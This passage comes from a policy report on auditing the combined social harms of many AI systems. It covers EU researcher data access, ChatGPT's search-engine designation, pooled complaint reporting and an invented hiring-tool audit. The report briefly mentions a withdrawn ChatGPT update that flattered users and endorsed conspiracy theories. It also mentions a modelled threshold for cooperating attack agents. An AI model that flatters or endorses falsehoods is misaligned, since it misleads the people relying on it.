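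If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The company must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to accept the changes.

Researchers' access to public data has been poor enough for the Commission to intervene. By October 2025 it had issued preliminary findings on this access against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (EU Reporter, 2025). In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Researchers have been able to request non-public data only since the end of October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect, so that process has a much shorter record.

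One of the first projects to use vetted data access examines a possible harm to a shared resource, media pluralism. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based nonprofit, is investigating whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results, undermine media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

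An experiment in which Google withheld overviews from randomly chosen users would be a better test of their effect on news sites than simply comparing how often people click when an overview appears and when it doesn't. Google may show overviews mostly for questions with short answers, and people asking those might not have clicked on a news site anyway. Suppose that in the experiment, 1,000 searches led to 150 visits to news sites when overviews were withheld and 90 when they weren't. Overviews would then have reduced visits by 60, or 40%.

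Even this result wouldn't show whether the public had become worse informed. Some of the 60 people may have found all they needed in the summary. But if news sites lost enough income to close a local office, everyone in the area could get less local news, including people who never use Google. An experiment on a few users can't detect this because the sites still earn money from everyone else. Researchers would also need data on publishers' revenue and how much original reporting they produce.

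Google's records also leave out people who ask ChatGPT about the news instead of searching. A site might lose 10% of its readers to Google's summaries and another 10% to chatbots, and close because of the combined loss.

### Why separate requests don't add up

Researchers can calculate some totals without linking anyone's records. If teenagers in a country spend an average of 60 minutes a day on each of two apps, counting non-users as zero, they average 120 minutes a day on the two combined, no matter who uses which app. Researchers could therefore calculate average combined exposure by adding two companies' figures, provided both cover the same age group and period.

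They can't get the number of heavy users this way. Suppose that time on each app follows a normal curve with an SD of 40 minutes. (This is a simplification, since nobody can spend less than zero minutes on an app.) The share of teenagers who spend more than four hours a day on the two apps combined then depends on the correlation ρ between time on one and time on the other, because the combined SD is

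√(40² + 40² + 2ρ × 40 × 40).

| Correlation between time on the two apps | Combined SD | Share above four hours |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (people who use one more use the other less) | 40 minutes | 0.1% |
| 0 (unrelated) | 57 minutes | 1.7% |
| 0.5 (heavy users of one also tend to use the other heavily) | 69 minutes | 4.2% |

Each company's records would look the same in all three cases. In a country with a million teenagers, the number above four hours could be about 1,300 or about 42,000. The same problem arises with well-being, because someone who sees dieting videos on four apps may be worse off than four people who each see them on one.

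Article 40 doesn't stop researchers from requesting data from several companies for the same project. Meta, Google, TikTok and OpenAI all have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the same regulator would handle the requests. But the article doesn't oblige companies to match their user records with one another. Without a shared identifier, a researcher might receive two data sets and be unable to tell which rows belong to the same person.

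Companies could match users by encrypted email addresses or phone numbers in a secure facility, but many people sign up with different details on different apps. Matching would also create an unusually revealing record of each person's life, and researchers would need a legal basis for it under EU data protection law. A panel of volunteers who let researchers link their accounts would be easier to justify. The panel could be small, because researchers need it mainly to estimate the correlation and can take the averages from the companies' complete records. Researchers would still have to check that volunteers move between apps much as other users do.

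### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. All three have until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, including assessing their effects on minors and users' well-being, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will also have to undergo annual audits and answer data requests from vetted researchers.

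ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT can now do that. But it can also answer without searching the web. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service", and it isn't settled how far the new duties extend to ordinary chat.

Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. In earlier cases such as Snapchat's, the Commission designated the social network and not the messaging service. On this precedent, OpenAI could argue that only search counts. However, Article 34 also covers risks from a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that chat is one of them. The same model generates both search and chat answers, and a user can move between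 them in one conversation.

The narrow reading would still be useful for news. Researchers could ask OpenAI which publishers ChatGPT cites and how often users click through. Combining those figures with Google's would give a better estimate of how many visits news sites lose to AI answers than either company's figures alone, though neither company can count people who would once have gone straight to a news site.

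Emotional dependence and homogenization are more likely to arise in ordinary chat than in search. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about a divorce may never trigger a web search, and a student who asks it for an essay topic may not either. If OpenAI assesses only search, it could write a thorough report in 2027 that mentions neither harm.

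## Proposals for auditing many AI systems together

Companies and auditors examine one service at a time under the DSA, and evaluators elsewhere mostly do the same. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) read 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, mostly outside studies and leaderboards. They scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of data labelers. A score of 0 meant the source reported no evaluation, and 3 meant it gave enough detail for a reader to make sense of the result.

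Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap is probably due to how the researchers chose sources. They counted a developer's report even if it left a subject out, but found outside studies by searching for evaluations of that subject.

Outsiders did most of the detailed work on bias, harmful content and unequal performance. But only developers know what a model cost to train or who labelled its data, and just 8% of their release reports mentioned labour conditions. Their reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. The researchers also interviewed ten people who worked for developers, one of whom said that companies run such evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulators.

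The study left out effects on society, such as inequality, because these depend on how people use a model. It therefore shows that coverage is patchy even for single models, but not how often anyone looks for aggregate harm. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) come closer to that question in *Measuring What Matters*, which collected 791 ethics measures from 257 computing papers. Of these measures, 57% assessed the model and 43% its output (some assessed both). Few dealt with interactions between parts of a system, and the review found little guidance on how bad a result should be before anyone acts on it. Most of the papers predate September 2023, so the review misses much of the recent work on shared errors.

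### Three levels of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed evaluating AI at three levels: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. For a tool that screens CVs, an evaluator might first check whether it gives equally good CVs the same score. The evaluator could then measure how often recruiters overrule the tool at the second level, and study who in the city ends up without a job at the third.

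The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, name algorithmic monoculture as a risk that appears only at the third level. They also note that some effects are too small to detect in individual interactions but matter across a society. When they surveyed existing evaluations in October 2023, they found that most tested capabilities and few covered the other two levels.

This framework helps evaluators see what they have left out, but it doesn't include a method for assessing products together. Its third level concerns the effect of a single AI system on society, so someone could complete all three levels for each of twenty hiring tools without checking whether the tools reject the same people. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out a similar gap in audits of finished applications, which may miss interactions with other systems that the developer doesn't control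 or even know about.

### Maps of shared suppliers

To study products together, an evaluator can start by finding out which ones share parts. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) presents a public map that covered 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications by March 2023. One of its 356 links shows that Microsoft's Bing search relied on OpenAI's GPT-4. An evaluator can use such links to find models where a single fault could affect many applications.

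In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced models back to their sources. They read the technical reports for 15 model families and recorded by hand everything the developers said they had used, including other models that generated, filtered or graded their data. They then did the same for many of those sources. They found 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps away from the finished model.

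Developers can't always see these connections. The team behind OLMo 3, an open model, avoided relying directly on Meta's Llama models because of their licence, but OLMo 3's training data included prompts that a Llama model had rewritten several steps earlier. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 repeated falsehoods generated by Claude 3, whose output had accidentally ended up in Claude 4's training data. Two rival hiring tools could pick up the same mistake this way without sharing a supplier.

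Both maps are incomplete. Hong and colleagues don't cover the products built on each model or the people who use them. Their maps of closed models are also much smaller, because the developers disclose less. More importantly, a shared ancestor doesn't prove that two models make the same mistakes, and models with no known connection can give the same wrong answers, as the Google and Writer models did. An evaluator can use a map to decide which products to compare first, but still has to test them.

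### Pooling people's complaints

In April 2025, users complained online that an update to ChatGPT had made it flatter them and endorse conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that detecting less obvious problems requires a more dependable method than online complaints. They propose that people report bad experiences with a particular system to an administrator, who pools the reports and acts if they show a pattern. As of June 2025, the researchers knew of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI.

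Similar schemes exist elsewhere. The US government's vaccine database, VAERS, has revealed several side effects. Mozilla used a browser extension, RegretsReporter, to collect complaints about YouTube's recommendations and found that people who didn't speak English were the worst affected. FairFare pooled ride-hailing drivers' pay records and produced statistics that influenced legislation. By contrast, the US consumer finance regulator forwards each complaint to the bank concerned but doesn't itself analyse the complaints together, and Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has come from its complaint database as a whole.

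*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that a rising number of complaints could mean that AI is doing more harm or only that more people are using it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares each group's share of the complaints with its share of the people affected by the system.

Suppose people over 55 are 10% of a hiring tool's applicants but send 17.5% of the complaints, which is 1.75 times their share of applicants. They may just be more willing to complain. But if they send at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harmed person as applicants overall, their risk of harm is still at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4, times the average.

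An administrator who keeps checking the figures will also see some patterns that are due to chance. With ten checks at the usual 5% level, as equal batches of data arrive, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. US drug regulators already correct for this when they monitor new medicines. The simplest reliable test in the study corrects for it by requiring a group to be more heavily over-represented when there are few reports. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants, and the administrator wants an alarm if its true share of complaints is above 15%. With 20 groups to monitor and a 5% limit on the overall risk of a false alarm, the group would have to send about 32% of the first 200 complaints, 23% of the first 1,000 or 17% of the first 10,000 to trigger the alarm.

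The researchers tried their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. The tests identified men aged 18 to 29 as a high-risk group after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and its strictness. Run in real time, they would have raised an alarm between late February and late April 2021. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, which made the task easier.

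Pooled reports are less suited to many aggregate harms. The test compares groups, so it would miss a harm that affected everyone equally, such as essays becoming more alike. Rejected applicants often don't know that software assessed them, let alone that five employers' tools made the same mistake. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children, adds that harms such as growing dependence rarely produce a single reportable event. A standard form proposed in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) would at least let people list other systems that may have contributed.

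### Indicators from ecology

Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, propose monitoring AI with indicators derived from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems, and give three examples. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar idea to estimate a critical population size for AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Above that size, a group of cooperating agents gains members faster than defenders can remove them, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. Testing one agent would not reveal this threshold. The estimate comes from a simplified model, and nobody knows whether real agents would behave this way.

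Ecologists also have a standard measure of diversity that would be easy to apply to AI products. They calculate the chance that two randomly chosen animals belong to the same species and divide 1 by it, which gives an "effective number" of species. If one chatbot has 70% of users and three others have 10% each, the chance that two users share a chatbot is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 52%. The effective number of chatbots is therefore 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. A regulator could track this number every year. However, the measure treats two nearly identical chatbots as completely different, so it would have to be combined with tests of how similar their answers are.

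### What rivers and banks can teach

Environmental regulators have decades of experience adding up small harms. Canada has required developers to assess cumulative effects since 1995, according to *The Scope and Focus of Cumulative Effects and Regional Assessment* by Blakley, Noble and MacLean. A company that wants to open a mine, for example, may have to assess the mine's effect on a river together with the effects of existing mines and dams. The assessment starts with what might be damaged, such as the river. An AI audit could likewise start with a city's job applicants, or with a teenager, and examine the combined effect of the AI systems they encounter.

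Cumulative effects assessment has worked less well than its supporters hoped. IAIA's *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment* (2019), a review of a decade of research, found weak guidance and inconsistent methods in many regions. *Cumulative Effects as a Decision‑Forcing Analysis* says that few studies have tested whether projects would have turned out differently without the assessment.

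*Cumulative effects* (Brescia, 2026) reports that project developers in Australia also have practical complaints. They struggle to get data from other companies but don't want to share their own. There are few clear limits on total damage, and developers fear that regulators will refuse a project because it pushes the total over the limit. AI companies would have the same reasons to object.

Governments can also withdraw the legal requirement to assess cumulative impacts. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) repealed the 1979 US rules on these impacts. In February 2026, the Interior Department dropped its own requirement to analyse them, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*.

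The comparison with AI is weakest on timing. A mine usually needs a permit before digging starts, which gives the regulator an obvious moment to demand an assessment. Companies can launch most AI products without a permit and change them every week. An assessment made at launch would soon be out of date, so an AI audit has to be repeated.

Banking regulators already run repeated stress tests, in which they give every large bank the same hypothetical crisis and calculate whether each would have enough capital to survive it. In 2009, US regulators tested 19 banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. An auditor of hiring tools could similarly test every tool on the same applicants.

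Most stress tests still judge each bank separately, so they can miss the damage that banks do to one another, for instance when many sell the same bonds at once and drive down the price. The Bank of England tried to include such effects in a 2023–24 exercise. It asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would react to the same market shock, then compared their plans. Some funds were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make, so the plans could not all have worked, though each might have looked sensible on its own.

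Banking regulators can compel banks to hand over their accounts, and they can express the result as a shortage of capital in dollars. An AI auditor would lack both advantages. There is no equivalent figure for a labour market in which the same people keep getting rejected. The common scenario transfers well to AI, but the auditor would need another way to decide what counts as failing.

### An illustration: hiring tools in one city

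The following example of an audit is invented, including its numbers. A city's labour office wants to know whether AI screening keeps suitable people out of clerical jobs. It defines the population as everyone who applied for a clerical job at any of the city's five largest employers during the year. This includes rejected applicants because a study of only the people hired would miss any such harm.

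The office asks each employer which screening tool it uses, who supplies it and which AI model it runs on. Each of the five tools comes from a different vendor, but three run on the same language model.

Next, the office links applicants' records across the employers. Each employer replaces an applicant's name and date of birth with a code, using a secret key held by a separate organisation. The same person gets the same code everywhere, so the office can fill in a matrix of people and decisions without knowing anyone's name. The matrix shows how many people were rejected by every employer they applied to, but the estimate of how many would be rejected everywhere by chance is unreliable because people stop applying once they find a job. The office therefore also recruits 3,000 applicants at random, with their consent, and has all five tools screen each of them. Researchers did much the same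 with pymetrics' models, though with only one vendor.

Experienced recruiters assess the 3,000 people without seeing the tools' decisions, to separate mistaken rejections from justified ones. They judge 2,100 suitable and 900 unsuitable. Each tool rejects 60% of applicants, including half of the suitable ones and about 83% of the unsuitable ones.

| Rejected by all five tools | Suitable applicants | Unsuitable applicants | Everyone |
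|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if everyone had the same 60% chance of rejection | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Expected if the tools decided independently within each group | 3.1% | 40.2% | 14.2% |
| Observed | 8.0% | 41.3% | 18.0% |

Under the simplest baseline, ten people in every hundred appear to be shut out because the tools behave alike. Most of that excess disappears in the second row, because all five tools tend to reject unsuitable people. The rest falls almost entirely on suitable applicants, of whom 168 were rejected by all five tools, compared with the 66 expected by chance.

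Before collecting any data, the office announced that it would open an investigation if the share of suitable applicants rejected everywhere was clearly more than double the second baseline. It defined "clearly" as the whole 99% confidence interval lying above that level. Double the baseline is 6.25%, and the interval runs from about 6.5% to 9.5%, so the result narrowly meets the test.

However, a different baseline would change the outcome. Suppose half of the suitable applicants are strong, with a 35% chance of rejection by each tool, and the other half are borderline, with a 65% chance. If the tools were independent, 6.1% of suitable applicants would then be rejected by every tool, and the observed 8% would be well below double that rate. The office should therefore ask recruiters for finer grades than "suitable" and "unsuitable", choose its main baseline before it sees the results, and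 publish the results under other reasonable baselines too.

Because the result is this fragile, meeting the threshold should lead to an investigation rather than a penalty. The office could replace two of the three related tools with tools that run on other models and reject just as many people. If the share of suitable applicants rejected everywhere then fell from 8% to 4%, the shared model would be the likely cause. The drop wouldn't show that the shared model had left fewer people employed, since other applicants may have filled the vacancies.

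The office repeats the audit every year with new applicants and also has the latest tools rescreen 1,000 of the original applicants. Those applications are the same, so any change in their results must come from the tools. The 99% standard is strict enough to allow for these repeated checks, since five yearly tests, each with a 1% risk of a false alarm, have a combined risk of less than 5%.

No city appears to have audited many AI systems together. New York City requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias, but the law doesn't require anyone to check whether different tools reject the same people.

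### Objections

The city can act without blaming employers, who may have done nothing wrong in the illustration, since each chose a tool that worked about as well as its rivals. Regulators require the largest banks, even those that have not misbehaved, to hold extra capital because their failure would hurt others. The city could similarly ask every employer that uses the shared model to have a person review a random sample of rejected applicants. If each employer's sample depended on how many people it screened, the whole burden would not fall on the newest customer, whose use of the model pushed the city past its threshold. Employers are unlikely to act voluntarily. Hatmi (2026) argues in *The Flattening* that no single firm has an incentive to preserve diversity of judgment, since the benefits of AI arrive sooner than the downsides.

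Vendors will worry about their trade secrets, but the office needs a tool's decisions, not its code, and it could publish only combined results. One vendor, pymetrics, let outside researchers study its records without giving every competitor access to its models. The list of suppliers is harder to obtain, because a vendor may not want rivals to know which model it uses and may not know what went into that model. A city would probably need a law requiring vendors to tell the auditor who their suppliers are.

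Critics can also object that the effects are small and contested. For hiring, this is only partly convincing, because being rejected everywhere matters a lot to the person even if it happens to few people. The best protection against exaggeration is to set the threshold in advance and publish the result whatever it is. Statistics can't determine whether the threshold should be twice the baseline or one and a half times, so elected officials should decide that openly. The critics' objection is much stronger for a citywide audit of lost attention or originality, because there is no agreed unit yet for setting a threshold.

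An audit that counts only the people whom AI rejects would also ignore AI's benefits. The tools may fill jobs faster, or select good people whom human recruiters would have overlooked. To compare the tools' selections with those of humans, the office could have the five employers' own recruiters screen the same 3,000 applicants. If all five employers' recruiters rejected the same 10% of suitable applicants, the tools' 8% would be an improvement, however similar the tools are. This is plausible, because the two dermatologists in the skin-lesion study made the same mistakes even more often than the AI models did.

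The most serious objection is that the auditor would hold a record of where everyone in the city had applied for work and who had turned them down. The codes offer limited protection, because anyone who knows that a neighbour applied to three particular employers in March might be able to pick out that person's row and see the employers' decisions. An employer could also use the file to avoid people whom others had rejected, which would create the harm the audit is meant to detect.

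The city could reduce this danger by banning any other use of the data and deleting the key after each audit. It could also give up the citywide file and rely on the 3,000 volunteers, who would provide most of the evidence anyway. The city would then not know how many people had been turned down everywhere, and people who distrust the authorities might not volunteer. These drawbacks are probably acceptable in the first year, because the sample would show whether the problem is serious enough to justify collecting everyone else's records.
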